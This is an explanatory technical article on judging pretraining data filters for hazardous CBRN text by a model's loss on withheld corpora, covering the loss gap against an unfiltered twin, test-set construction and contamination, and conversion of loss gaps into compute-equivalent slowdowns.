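# Measuring pretraining filters by a model's loss on withheld hazardous text

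## What is measured when a filter is judged by loss?

Pretraining data filtering removes text on chosen subjects from the data a developer uses to train a language model. The aim is to keep the model from learning what that text contains. Developers filter for many reasons, but the concern here is text that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. One way to test whether such a filter worked is to give the finished model hazardous text it has never seen and measure its loss, which is how badly it predicts that text.

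Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model. The developer splits a huge body of text, mostly web pages, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The model learns facts about viruses during this stage because they help it predict text about viruses.

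A filter is a rule or classifier that removes documents or single tokens from the data before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one for hazardous biology. Documents that contain two or more terms from a blocklist of technical terms go to a classifier, a small model that judges the whole text. The strictest version left out the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist caught, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Not all safety filters target weapons-related text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered out sexual content and personal data, and left filters for individual harms to future training runs.

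### Why a count of removed documents is not enough

A figure like 8.42% is easy to produce, but it describes the training data, and the developer needs information about the model.

One problem is that text on a subject also appears in documents that are mostly about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) examined this for medicine, a harmless subject that they used in place of a hazardous one. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents in a large educational web corpus, and only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents had no medical tokens, so at least 59% contained some medical text but would be kept by the document filter. The token classifier behind this count makes mistakes too, so a few of those tokens will be false positives, but even with a fair number of them,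 much of the medical text would still be in documents that the filter keeps.

A model can learn from fragments of this sort. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, picked up basic French even though its training documents were in English, with only an occasional quoted French phrase.

It is also hard to judge how much a leak matters from its size. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the subject to remove, and varied the share of Spanish text that slipped past the filter. The models' loss on Spanish fell quickly once even a little of it got through. A filter that catches nearly all of the target text can therefore produce a model much closer to an unfiltered one than its catch rate would suggest. Much of what a cautious filter removes is harmless,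 so the amount removed overstates how much hazardous text it caught. Shilov and colleagues put the precision of the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* at 44% at the setting where it finds 98% of the hazardous documents, which means that more than half of the documents it flags are not hazardous.

A classifier's score on labelled examples may not show how well it will filter pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several CBRN classifiers at Anthropic by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that get flagged). The best classifier, a large model prompted with a written definition of harmful content, scored 0.96 out of 1. But when they added it as a second step after a classifier that needed less compute and trained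 models on the filtered data, the two-step filter slightly raised the models' score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. They suspect that the synthetic documents they had used to test the classifiers did not resemble real pretraining data.

That leaves testing the trained model. O'Brien and colleagues observed in August 2025 that several frontier companies had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of how it evaluated the outcome.

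### What multiple-choice questions can miss

Chen and colleagues used the obvious test, which is to ask the model questions. They trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, and drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. They then tested each pair on hazardous questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for weapons-relevant expertise. Random guessing scores 25%. At the filter setting they chose, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points).

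Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, which is correct on their definition because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing and the filter removed 2.9 of those points. But 8.7 points is a small range to measure within. If the two uncertainties are independent standard errors, the reduction is 33%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. The effect is probably real, but a developer would struggle to compare two decent filters with this measure. Once a filtered model is guessing, a better filter also cannot lower its accuracy any further.

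A model can also answer multiple-choice questions correctly without the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, well above both Anthropic figures for the benchmark.

Loss on running text avoids some of these problems. It has no floor at guessing level, there are no answer options to exploit, and every token gives a graded result, whereas a question is only marked right or wrong. Chen and colleagues measured loss, as perplexity, only on harmless prose and code, to check that the filter had not hurt performance there. They report only accuracy for hazardous material.

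### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Take a text of $N$ tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_N$. For each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A higher loss means the model predicted the text less well. Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. For example, if the text is "people with type 1 diabetes need to inject" and the next token is "insulin", a model that gave "insulin" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats at that position, while one that gave it a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 nats.

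Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

$$\text{PPL} = e^{L}$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats. It is the number of tokens a model would be choosing among if it had the same loss and every token were equally likely. A loss of 2.50 nats is a perplexity of 12.2, and 2.80 nats is 16.4. The exponential stretches differences at the high end, so a filter's effect can look larger in perplexity than in nats, although the information is identical.

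Loss and perplexity are both averages per token, so comparing them can mislead when two models split text into tokens differently. For example, one model's tokenizer, the program that splits the text, might turn 9,000 bytes of text (a byte is about one character in plain English) into 2,000 tokens, or 4.5 bytes per token, while another's makes 2,500. If both models assign the whole text the same probability, for a total loss of 5,000 nats, the first model's loss is 2.50 nats per token and the second's is 2.00, with perplexities of 12.2 and 7.4. The second model predicts the text no better than the first, and its figures are lower only because the same total is divided by more tokens.

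Bits per byte repairs this by dividing the total by the length of the raw text, which no tokenizer can change. If the text is $B$ bytes long,

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{N \cdot L}{B \cdot \ln 2}$$

where $\ln 2$ converts nats to bits. At 4.5 bytes per token, 2.50 nats is about 0.80 bits per byte, and the second model in the example comes out at 0.80 as well. Some researchers divide by characters instead; *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (2024) defines that version as the average cross-entropy per character, cross-entropy being another name for the loss.

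Losses must be compared in bits per byte when the models have different tokenizers, for instance when comparing one company's filtered model with another company's unfiltered model. Models that share a tokenizer can be compared in nats per token. They must still be tested on the same text in the same way, since a model given more of the preceding text at each step will usually predict better.

### The loss gap and the unfiltered twin

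A loss of 2.80 nats on medical text means very little alone. Small models predict everything badly. Journal articles are harder to predict than children's stories, whatever the model has read. To isolate the filter's contribution one needs an unfiltered twin, a second model with the same architecture, tokenizer, amount of training and settings, which trained on the full data. The loss gap is the difference between the two on the same text:

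$$\Delta L = L_{\text{filtered}} - L_{\text{unfiltered}}$$

If the filtered model has a loss of 2.80 and its twin 2.50, the gap is 0.30 nats. The filtered model's perplexity is then $e^{0.30} \approx 1.35$ times as high, which means it gave the actual tokens about 26% less probability on (geometric) average. The difficulty of the text and the general weakness of the models affect both losses, so they mostly cancel in the difference.

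Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison using perplexity. They divided the filtered model's perplexity by the unfiltered model's and subtracted the ratio from 2, so a score of 1 means no change. A loss gap of 0.30 nats would give a score of 0.65.

The gap in loss should be large on the forget domain, the subject that the filter is meant to remove, and near zero on the retain domain, the subjects that the model should still know. For a fair test, the forget-domain text has to be a withheld corpus, meaning text kept out of the training data of every model in the comparison. Measuring both domains matters because a filter that raised loss equally on virology and cookery would have made the model worse in general, without making it particularly ignorant of virology.

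Removing documents shortens the training set, which makes it hard to train two models that differ only in their data. Something has to replace the removed text if both models are to train for equally long. Chen and colleagues drew on a larger pool. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through their remaining data, to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the baseline. In a second experiment, on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues removed the biology articles and trained for the same number of steps on what was left. Their filtered models ended up slightly better than the unfiltered twin on general non-biology text, because they had trained more on such text. A small negative gap on retain text is therefore not an anomaly. The twin comparison always measures the effect of replacing some text with other text, not of removal alone.

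A twin also costs as much to train as the filtered model. That is very expensive for a frontier system, which is one reason most published measurements come from small models.

### The medical experiment

Rathi and Radford made the most extensive of these measurements, and much of what follows draws on their work. They could not train models large enough to show actual dangerous capabilities, so they chose medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping related subjects, especially biology. Their fairly narrow definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, physiology, virology and medical genetics, but excludes psychiatry, public health and health policy. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. They chose it over the general version of the same corpus because, in early trials, even their largest models learned too little medicine from the general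 version to do well on medical benchmarks.

They trained models of six sizes on this data, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each with an amount of text suited to its size. They compared four treatments at each size.

| Treatment | What happens to medical text in training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | The model trains on all of it |
| Document filtering | Every document that the classifier flags is gone, harmless parts included |
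| Token filtering by loss masking | The model reads flagged tokens as context, but its errors in predicting them lead to no adjustment |
| Token filtering by removal | A neutral placeholder stands where each flagged token was, and errors on the placeholder lead to no adjustment |

Of the two kinds of token filtering, loss masking keeps sentences whole, which helps the model learn the harmless words around a medical term, but the model may still learn something about the term from reading it. Removal prevents this by taking the term out completely, but it leaves gaps in the text.

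Rathi and Radford labeled tokens with a classifier built on a 224-million-parameter language model that reads in both directions, since the text on either side of a word like "virus" can determine whether it belongs to medicine or computing. They measured loss on three sets of text: PubMed articles for medicine, bioRxiv preprints for biology, and articles from arXiv and PhilPapers for everything else. All the models share one tokenizer, so their losses are comparable in nats. The largest gap was on medical text, which the 1.8-billion-parameter token-removal model predicted only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute.

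Rathi and Radford caution that loss is "privileged" by loss masking, because masking removes the training signal on medical tokens and so acts directly on the loss later used to judge it. They also tested their largest models on medical questions. Shilov and colleagues, who relied on loss because their models were too small for the WMDP benchmark, likewise warn that it may not reflect what a model can do on a task.

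### Loss as a way of choosing what to remove

Loss can also be used to build a filter, which is easy to confuse with using it to judge one. *Measuring a Language Model* (2024), an introduction to perplexity, mentions that perplexity can be used to select training data, and one of the classifiers that Chen and colleagues tried, called Holdout Loss, does this. They made a "canary" model specialised in harmful CBRN material, in one version by training it further on harmful documents and in another by putting such documents in its prompt. They then ran the canary and an ordinary model on each candidate document. If the canary's perplexity was markedly lower, the document probably resembled the harmful material, so the method flagged it for removal.

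Selecting documents by loss uses nearly the same arithmetic as measuring a loss gap, since both compare two models on one text. In selection, the same two models are run on many documents to decide on each one before pretraining begins. Evaluation uses a fixed text and models trained on different data to judge a filter after it has been applied, and the filter can be of any kind. Chen and colleagues' final filter did not compare losses. Two other classifiers had the best F1 scores, 0.96 and 0.94, and they picked the second because the first was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus. A developer who used loss for both selection and evaluation would need separate hazardous texts for each, so that the filter was not tested on the same documents that defined its target.

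## Which texts should be withheld for the test?

The loss gap depends heavily on the text used to measure it. To build a withheld corpus, researchers choose sources, remove off-topic text and anything the models may have seen in training, and pick other texts for comparison. Each step can change the gap even when the filter stays the same.

### Choosing the sources

The easiest approach is to use a collection that already covers one subject, as Rathi and Radford did with PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, did the same for subjects closer to real hazards. They were testing a way of confining each sensitive subject to a removable part of the model, and they trained models on filtered data for comparison. They took virology papers from Europe PMC, a repository of life-sciences literature, and nuclear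 physics papers from arXiv and the US Department of Energy's research repository. For cybersecurity, they used three arXiv categories: cryptography and security, networking, and operating systems. The last subject was Lisp code, which stood in for a company's private code because Lisp is a fairly rare programming language.

Sorting by source avoids the need to judge each document, but it is crude. A paper on network routing counts as cybersecurity. Virology on ordinary web pages stays in the general training data because it does not come from Europe PMC, so a model trained without the virology papers can still learn some virology. The gap then measures the effect of removing the papers, which may be smaller than the effect of removing the whole subject.

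Biological databases allow finer sorting. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models to fill in hidden letters in proteins, which can be written as strings with one letter per amino acid. These models therefore have a loss much like a text model's. The team counted a protein as viral if a standard taxonomy database assigned it to a virus, then defined five nested groups: proteins from all viruses, viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and the like), viruses that infect humans, viral pathogens of concern, and influenza A. They sampled test proteins from each group after excluding the next narrower group, so each viral protein belongs to exactly one test set.

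Reporting loss by viral family shows which viruses the filtered model predicts worse. In the largest model, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about three quarters of the rise in loss, which a single average would have hidden. Similarly, if most documents in a hazardous text corpus are about one agent, the average mainly measures loss on that agent, so it makes sense to divide the corpus by topic and report each part.

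*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured medical loss on PubMed, a ready-made collection, and on held-out web pages that its own classifier had scored as medical. The paper studied a training method that combines filtering with active suppression of the unwanted subject, using medicine as the stand-in. It trained on the same educational web corpus that Rathi and Radford used.

| Study | Forget-domain test text | Comparison text | What decides the subject |
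|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | PubMed articles | bioRxiv, arXiv and PhilPapers articles | Source, then two cleaning passes by models |
| Roland and colleagues | Papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics; Lisp code | Web text, general arXiv papers, other code | Source and arXiv category |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins from five groups | 3,000 non-viral proteins | Taxonomy database |
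| Glarou and Jaggi | PubMed; web pages scored as medical | bioRxiv and arXiv abstracts, PhilPapers; web pages that passed the filter | Source and authors' subject labels; a classifier for the web pages |

### Removing copies of training text

Other websites may quote or repost the test text, so copies can remain in the training data even when the test files are left out. Suppose the unfiltered data contains copies of 2% of the test text, and the filter removes them. The model trained on the unfiltered data may memorise those passages and predict them at 0.5 nats per token instead of 2.5. That lowers its average loss by 0.04 nats, so the gap between the two models comes out as 0.34 when it should be 0.30. The extra 0.04 comes from memory of particular sentences and has little to do with knowledge of the subject. Researchers should therefore search the full unfiltered data for copies of the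 test text, because a search of the filtered data alone would miss the ones the filter removed.

Maiwald and colleagues were the most careful about this. They started from a database that keeps one representative of each group of similar proteins. They removed from training any protein homologous to a test protein, meaning similar because of shared ancestry. Before each evaluation, they also dropped any remaining test proteins that were near-duplicates of training ones. For text, the nearest equivalent is to search for long runs of words that appear in both the training and test sets.

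Rathi and Radford describe no such search. Glarou and Jaggi took their PubMed test articles from a different part of the collection than the articles they used for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). This keeps the test articles out of the fine-tuning data, but the web pages used for pretraining may still contain copies. Copies would probably have made the medical gaps somewhat too large in both studies, though it is hard to tell how much this matters.

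Researchers can also remove too much. The unfiltered twin has to learn the subject from documents other than the test text. If researchers deleted everything resembling that text from the training data, the twin would not learn the subject either, and the gap in loss between it and the filtered model would disappear.

### Cleaning documents and tokens

A subject collection always contains some text on other subjects, which usually shrinks the gap. If a fifth of the tokens in a medical corpus are not medical and both models predict them equally well, a gap of 0.30 nats on the medical tokens becomes an average of 0.24 over the whole corpus.

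To clean their test text, Rathi and Radford first had Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, remove non-medical documents from the medical set and medical documents from the other sets. They then removed unrelated tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable topic. They picked 600 features with medical descriptions from Gemma 2 9B, a model made by Google. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded very strongly to it (four standard deviations above their average). It also counted if it was next to a medical token and at least one of the features responded to it at all. This second rule lets the label spread along a phrase, so that all of "insert the catheter" counts as medical and not just "catheter".

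Excluding off-topic tokens can change the result a lot. If only half the tokens are medical, as in the web documents that Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged, and the filter changes the loss only on those tokens, measuring on them alone doubles the gap. A gap measured this way is therefore not comparable with one measured on all tokens, even for the same filter, and a study should report which it used. It is also better to leave the off-topic tokens in the text and exclude them only from the average loss, because cutting them out leaves broken sentences, which are hard to predict whatever the model knows about medicine.

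Glarou and Jaggi used a simpler method for bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints where authors choose a subject for each paper. They set aside eight subjects close to medicine, including immunology, microbiology and pathology, and used the other 18 as biology. This split is coarse, since a paper with any label can touch on medicine, but the labels do not depend on any model.

### Choosing the comparison texts

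The most useful comparison is usually the subject closest to the one being filtered out, such as biology when the filter targets medicine, because the filter does the most accidental damage there.

Glarou and Jaggi's results show that a filter can look very precise when tested only on general web text, even if it damages a neighboring field. Their filter removed 20% of the tokens in the corpus to catch nearly all the medical documents, and more than half of the documents it removed were not medical. In their 113-million-parameter models, this filter on its own slightly lowered the loss on general web text, by 0.03 nats. But it raised the loss on bioRxiv abstracts about 1.3 times as much as it raised the loss on PubMed. By this measure, it damaged biology at least as much as medicine, though some of the difference may come from format, since the bioRxiv texts are only abstracts.

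Texts on distant subjects are still worth including because they show whether the model has become worse in general. At least one comparison text should also have the same format as the forget-domain text. Roland and colleagues included general arXiv papers in the training data of all their models and converted them in the same way as the papers on sensitive subjects, so that differences in loss would reflect subject matter rather than the layout of academic papers.

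### When the filter also chooses the test

If a developer uses the same filter to choose the test texts, the test will leave out the kinds of text that the filter misses. Suppose a filter recognises medicine mainly by clinical terms. It removes hospital leaflets and journal articles but misses web pages where people discuss home remedies in everyday words, so the model learns from those pages. The test will then contain leaflets and articles but no pages about home remedies. The gap will be large, but the developer will not find out what the model learned from the pages that got through.

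In Glarou and Jaggi's study, the missing part is nearly half of the medical documents. On a labelled sample of web documents, their filter caught 99% of the medical ones. The stricter cut-off they used to select medical test pages caught only 51%, presumably the most obviously medical ones. Another 48% fall between the two cut-offs and appear in neither web test set. The remaining 1% passed the filter, and any of these that were held out count as general text, because the general test set consists of held-out pages that passed the filter. That set also excludes harmless pages that the filter removed by mistake, so it cannot show what the model lost when they were removed.

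The 99% figure also depends on labels from another language model. That model reached an F1 score of 0.89 on 300 documents that Glarou and Jaggi had labelled by hand. That is good, but if the labelling model fails to recognise some kind of medical page, those pages do not count as misses.

The remedy is to add text that the classifier did not help choose. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that their web test sets may share blind spots with the filter, and they also report PubMed loss. If the gap is large on the web pages but small on PubMed, one likely explanation is that the filtered model learned medicine from documents the filter missed. Another is that the web corpus never taught the unfiltered twin much of what is in PubMed. If the gap is large on both, the filter's blind spots are less likely to explain the result. But PubMed loss cannot show whether the model learned about home remedies,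 because PubMed doesn't contain much about them either.

Cleaning the test text can also introduce circularity. Rathi and Radford trained their document classifier on labels from Claude Sonnet 4 and their token classifier on labels from the sparse autoencoder, then used the same two labellers to clean the test text. If a labeller mislabels some kind of medical text as non-medical, the filter will tend to leave that text in the training data, and the cleaning will tend to delete it from the test. The problem is smaller here than with a test set chosen entirely by classifier, because PubMed is an independent source and the cleaning can only remove text from it. Reporting the gap before and after cleaning would be a simple check.

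For medicine, an even better option is to have people read a random sample of web pages and pick out the medical ones. These pages would have the same style as the training data, and no classifier would have selected them. Glarou and Jaggi's figures imply that roughly 9% of the documents in their corpus are medical, so reading 1,000 pages would produce about 90. Text that would help someone build a weapon is presumably far rarer, and a random sample might contain none. For real hazards, someone has to look for the text where it is known to exist.

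### What a stand-in leaves out

Medicine is a convenient topic to withhold because it is harmless, common on the web and easy to test with questions. Rathi and Radford based their definition of it mostly on the topics in three sets of medical exam questions. A real hazard lacks these advantages.

One difference is how common the subject is. An unfiltered model trains on a great deal of medical text and learns it fairly well, so a filter can remove a lot of that knowledge. If the subject is rare, the unfiltered model may learn little about it, and the gap in loss between the filtered and unfiltered models could be small even if the filter is perfect. Roland and colleagues came closer to the rare case. In their main experiment, each sensitive subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text, a ratio of about 1 to 400.

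The test text also differs in kind from what someone trying to do the work would need. Most of it in these studies is scientific writing, and a scientific article mainly reports findings and why they matter. Doing the work requires protocols, which are step-by-step instructions, and tacit know-how, the practical skill that people pick up in a laboratory and seldom write down. A model might predict virology articles badly and still be able to help with a protocol, or the other way round. Loss on a corpus of protocols could partly show whether a model can help, but loss on text can't measure knowledge that nobody has written down.

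Hazardous subjects may also be harder to separate from legitimate ones than medicine is from biology. Roland and colleagues point out that when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. The nearest retained subject would then be something like vaccine research, which would share much of its vocabulary and many of its facts with the text the filter is meant to remove.

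Although Maiwald and colleagues worked with the actual viruses of concern, they say that their tests measure how well a model handles viral proteins, not its ability to cause harm. They add that no benchmarks yet exist for converting one into the other for such models. Glarou and Jaggi similarly say that their medical results do not establish what would happen with hazardous subjects. Stand-in texts can show whether the measurement works at all, for instance whether the gap in loss grows when a filter catches more. But a developer who wants to know whether a particular weapons filter worked needs weapons-relevant text.

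### Testing on text that nobody can publish

That text cannot simply go on a public website, because gathering documents in one place saves a malicious reader the work of finding them, even if every document is already public. Maiwald and colleagues took all their sequences from public sources, but they did not release the filtered data, the withheld data, the trained models or the fine-tuning code. Web crawlers may also collect a test corpus once it is online, and later models may train on it.

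A small number of organisations, possibly government institutes, could hold the text and run the test for others. Several of the people who did the protein study work at the UK AI Security Institute, and its first author is also affiliated with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The test is simple to run because the model never has to write anything.

Getting the models and the text into the same place is harder. If a developer has published a filtered model's weights, the institute can download them and run the model on its own machines. But it also needs the unfiltered twin, which the developer may not want to share because it was trained on the hazardous material. Alternatively, the institute could send the text to the developer, who would then have to keep it out of logs and future training data and show it only to staff cleared to handle such material.

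Checking for copies has the same difficulty, because it requires both the test text and the training data. Instead of handing over their documents, the two sides could compare hashes, which are short codes computed from pieces of text. It is practically impossible to recover a long passage from its hash. Matching hashes would show which passages appear in both collections, but this method would find only exact copies and miss paraphrases.

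The institute could then publish each model's average loss on each topic, the uncertainty, and the number of documents and tokens, with the same figures for public comparison texts. It should not publish the loss on each token, because anyone who had the model and a precise list of those losses could reconstruct the text by finding, at each position, the token whose probability matches the published loss.

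Outsiders would have to trust that the secret corpus was well made. The institute could make this easier by using the same procedure to build a corpus on a harmless subject, such as medicine, and publishing everything about it, including the documents. Other researchers could then check the medical corpus for copies, off-topic text and circular selection. Any mistakes they found in the procedure would probably affect the secret corpus too.

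## How is a loss gap turned into an interpretable number?

A developer who learns that a filter produced a loss gap of 0.30 nats on medical text can't tell from that number alone whether the gap is large, because the same number of nats can represent very different amounts of learning. Shilov and colleagues point out that lowering a model's loss from 10 to 9 takes much less data and compute than lowering it from 3 to 2. A model with a loss of 10 is close to guessing and still has easy things to learn, such as which words are common. Roland and colleagues add that the amount of learning behind a gap also depends on the difficulty of the text and the size of the model, so 0.30 nats on virology papers and 0.30 nats on Lisp code may not be equally large setbacks.

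The usual solution is to restate the loss as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A filtered model's compute-equivalent loss is the compute at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on the same text. If the filtered model trained with 1,000 units of compute and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical text with 50, the filter's effect on that text is equivalent to a 20-fold cut in training compute.

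### From a loss to an amount of compute

To make the conversion, researchers need to know how the loss of unfiltered models falls as compute grows. They can train several unfiltered models with different amounts of compute and measure each one's loss on the withheld corpus. The points usually lie close to a power law:

$$L(C) = a\,C^{-\beta}$$

Here $C$ is compute, and $a$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the points. If both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line with slope $-\beta$. Solving for $C$ gives the compute at which an unfiltered model reaches any given loss:

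$$C(L) = \left(\frac{a}{L}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Putting the filtered model's loss into this formula gives its compute-equivalent loss. The compute slowdown is the twin's compute divided by that amount:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C(L_{\text{unfiltered}})}{C(L_{\text{filtered}})} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{filtered}}}{L_{\text{unfiltered}}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The constant $a$ cancels, so the slowdown depends only on the exponent and the ratio of the two losses. The slowdown is also the same in nats per token and bits per byte if the models share a tokenizer, because changing the unit then multiplies every loss by the same factor.

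Suppose the unfiltered twin has a loss of 2.5 nats, the filtered model has a loss of 3.0, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The filtered model's loss is 1.2 times as high, and $1.2^{1/\beta} = 1.2^{20} \approx 38$, so an unfiltered model would reach a loss of 3.0 with about 1/38 of the compute.

Raising the ratio to the 20th power makes the slowdown very sensitive to small errors. If the measured loss of the filtered model is 1% too high, the slowdown is 22% too high. An exponent of 0.04 would give a slowdown of 95, and 0.06 would give 21. Off-topic text in the test also affects the slowdown more than it affects the gap in nats. If half the tokens have nothing to do with medicine and both models predict them at 2.5 nats, the filtered model's average loss drops from 3.0 to 2.75. This halves the gap but cuts the slowdown from 38 to about 7.

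### The effect of an irreducible loss

A pure power law implies that the loss would eventually fall to zero with enough compute. That can't be right for real text, because nobody can predict every word a writer will choose. Many scaling formulas therefore include an irreducible loss, a floor that no model can get below. *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) gives a common version, in which $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training text:

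$$L(N, D) = L_{\infty} + aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

The floor is $L_{\infty}$. The other two terms are the extra loss that comes from the model being too small and from its having read too little. When size and text grow together with compute, the formula can be simplified to a floor plus a single power of compute, and the slowdown becomes

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{filtered}} - L_{\infty}}{L_{\text{unfiltered}} - L_{\infty}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

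where $\beta$ is now the exponent on compute. With a floor of 1.5 nats and an exponent of 0.15, the same losses of 2.5 and 3.0 give $1.5^{6.67}$, or about 15, instead of 38.

It would be hard to tell from a few models which curve is right. Starting from a loss of 2.5, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.27 nats on the curve without a floor and by 0.29 on the curve with one. The curves differ more at higher losses, such as the filtered model's. None of the three studies that report compute-equivalent figures for filters includes a floor in its curve. Leaving it out matters little if unfiltered models have been tested at losses as high as the filtered model's, because a straight line on logarithmic axes fits a gently bent curve well over a short range. Beyond the tested range, the choice of curve can change the compute-equivalent figure a lot.

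### Slowdown across models of different sizes

Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with their series of six unfiltered ones. These models were compute-optimal, which means that the amount of training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the allocation that gets the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the medical slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and around 30-fold with document filtering. (The formula in their appendix divides the unfiltered model's compute by the filtered model's, which gives a number below 1 when a filter works. The headline figures are the inverse.)

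They plotted the slowdown at each model size and called the result a relative scaling law, a method they credit to Held and colleagues (2025) as well as to Shilov and colleagues. A relative scaling law describes how far one series of models lags behind another as both get more compute. If the unfiltered models' loss falls with exponent $\beta$ and the filtered models' with a smaller exponent $\beta'$, the slowdown grows with compute:

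$$\text{slowdown} \propto C^{\,1 - \beta'/\beta}$$

Rathi and Radford found smaller exponents for the filtered models on medical text. When the exponents differ in this way, a filter can get stronger as models grow, as measured by the compute slowdown, while the gap in nats barely changes. Suppose the earlier pair with losses of 2.5 and 3.0 has exponents of 0.05 for the unfiltered models and 0.04 for the filtered ones. With 100 times more compute, the losses fall to 1.99 and 2.50. The slowdown rises from 38 to 96, but the gap grows only from 0.50 to 0.51 nats.

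The slowdown measures how much less compute an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered one, not how much extra training would make up for the filter. To catch up with its twin, the filtered model in the example would have to bring its loss down from 3.0 to 2.5 at its own slower rate, which takes $1.2^{25} \approx 95$ times more compute, not 38. If the filtered models' exponent is smaller, restoring the performance lost in a 7,000-fold slowdown would likewise take more than 7,000 times more training on the filtered data.

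### Is the 7,000-fold figure inside the measured range?

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. In a compute-optimal series, parameters and tokens grow in proportion, so compute grows with the square of model size. The largest model in Rathi and Radford's series has about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it used roughly 870 times as much compute.

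A 7,000-fold slowdown is about eight times larger than that. The unfiltered model that matches the token-removal model would have about 22 million parameters, while the smallest in the series has 61 million. Rathi and Radford say they found the matching compute by linear interpolation on logarithmic axes, which works between measured points. It appears they had to extend the line beyond those points, but they don't mention doing so. They trained a 13-million-parameter model, which would have covered the gap, but they describe it only as part of a classifier. The document-filtering figure doesn't have this problem, because a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, between the 224-million and 521-million models they trained.

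Extending the line is risky because its slope may change. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the slope of loss against compute on logarithmic axes depends on the range of compute considered. If there is an irreducible loss, the curve is steeper at low compute, so an unfiltered model would not have to shrink as far to reach the filtered model's high loss, and the true slowdown would be less than 7,000-fold. A safer conclusion is that the slowdown is above roughly 870-fold, because the largest token-removal model predicts medical text worse than the smallest unfiltered model does. Even this lower bound is far larger than the effect of document filtering.

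### A ratio along one training run

Training a series of unfiltered models is expensive, so Roland and colleagues used the learning curve of a single model, meaning its loss at successive points in training. Their measure, the compute ratio, is the fraction of the unfiltered model's training at which its loss matched the filtered model's final loss.

Their main experiment used 800-million-parameter models. The training text was about 83% educational web pages, 15% ordinary code, 1% general scientific papers, and 1% text on the four sensitive subjects combined. The unfiltered baseline trained on everything. Four filtered models trained on the general data plus one sensitive subject each, and a fifth trained on the general data alone, so each subject was missing from four of the five. They repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using a filtered model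 whose only sensitive subject was virology. The sensitive text stayed at 1% of the general data throughout.

They measured the baseline's loss on each subject about 100 times during training, at equal intervals, and fitted this curve to the results:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $s$ is the number of training steps completed, which stands in for compute because every step of a given model costs the same. The shift $s_0$ lets the curve fit the early part of training. Inverting the curve gives the step at which the baseline reaches a loss $\ell$:

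$$L^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

The compute ratio is then

$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{filtered}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

where both losses are final ones. A ratio of 1 means that the filter made no difference, and a perfect filter would bring the ratio close to 0 on the forget domain. Roland and colleagues left out the floor on purpose. With a floor, the curve would have no answer for a model whose loss was below it, whereas without one, any model that does better than the baseline gets a ratio above 1.

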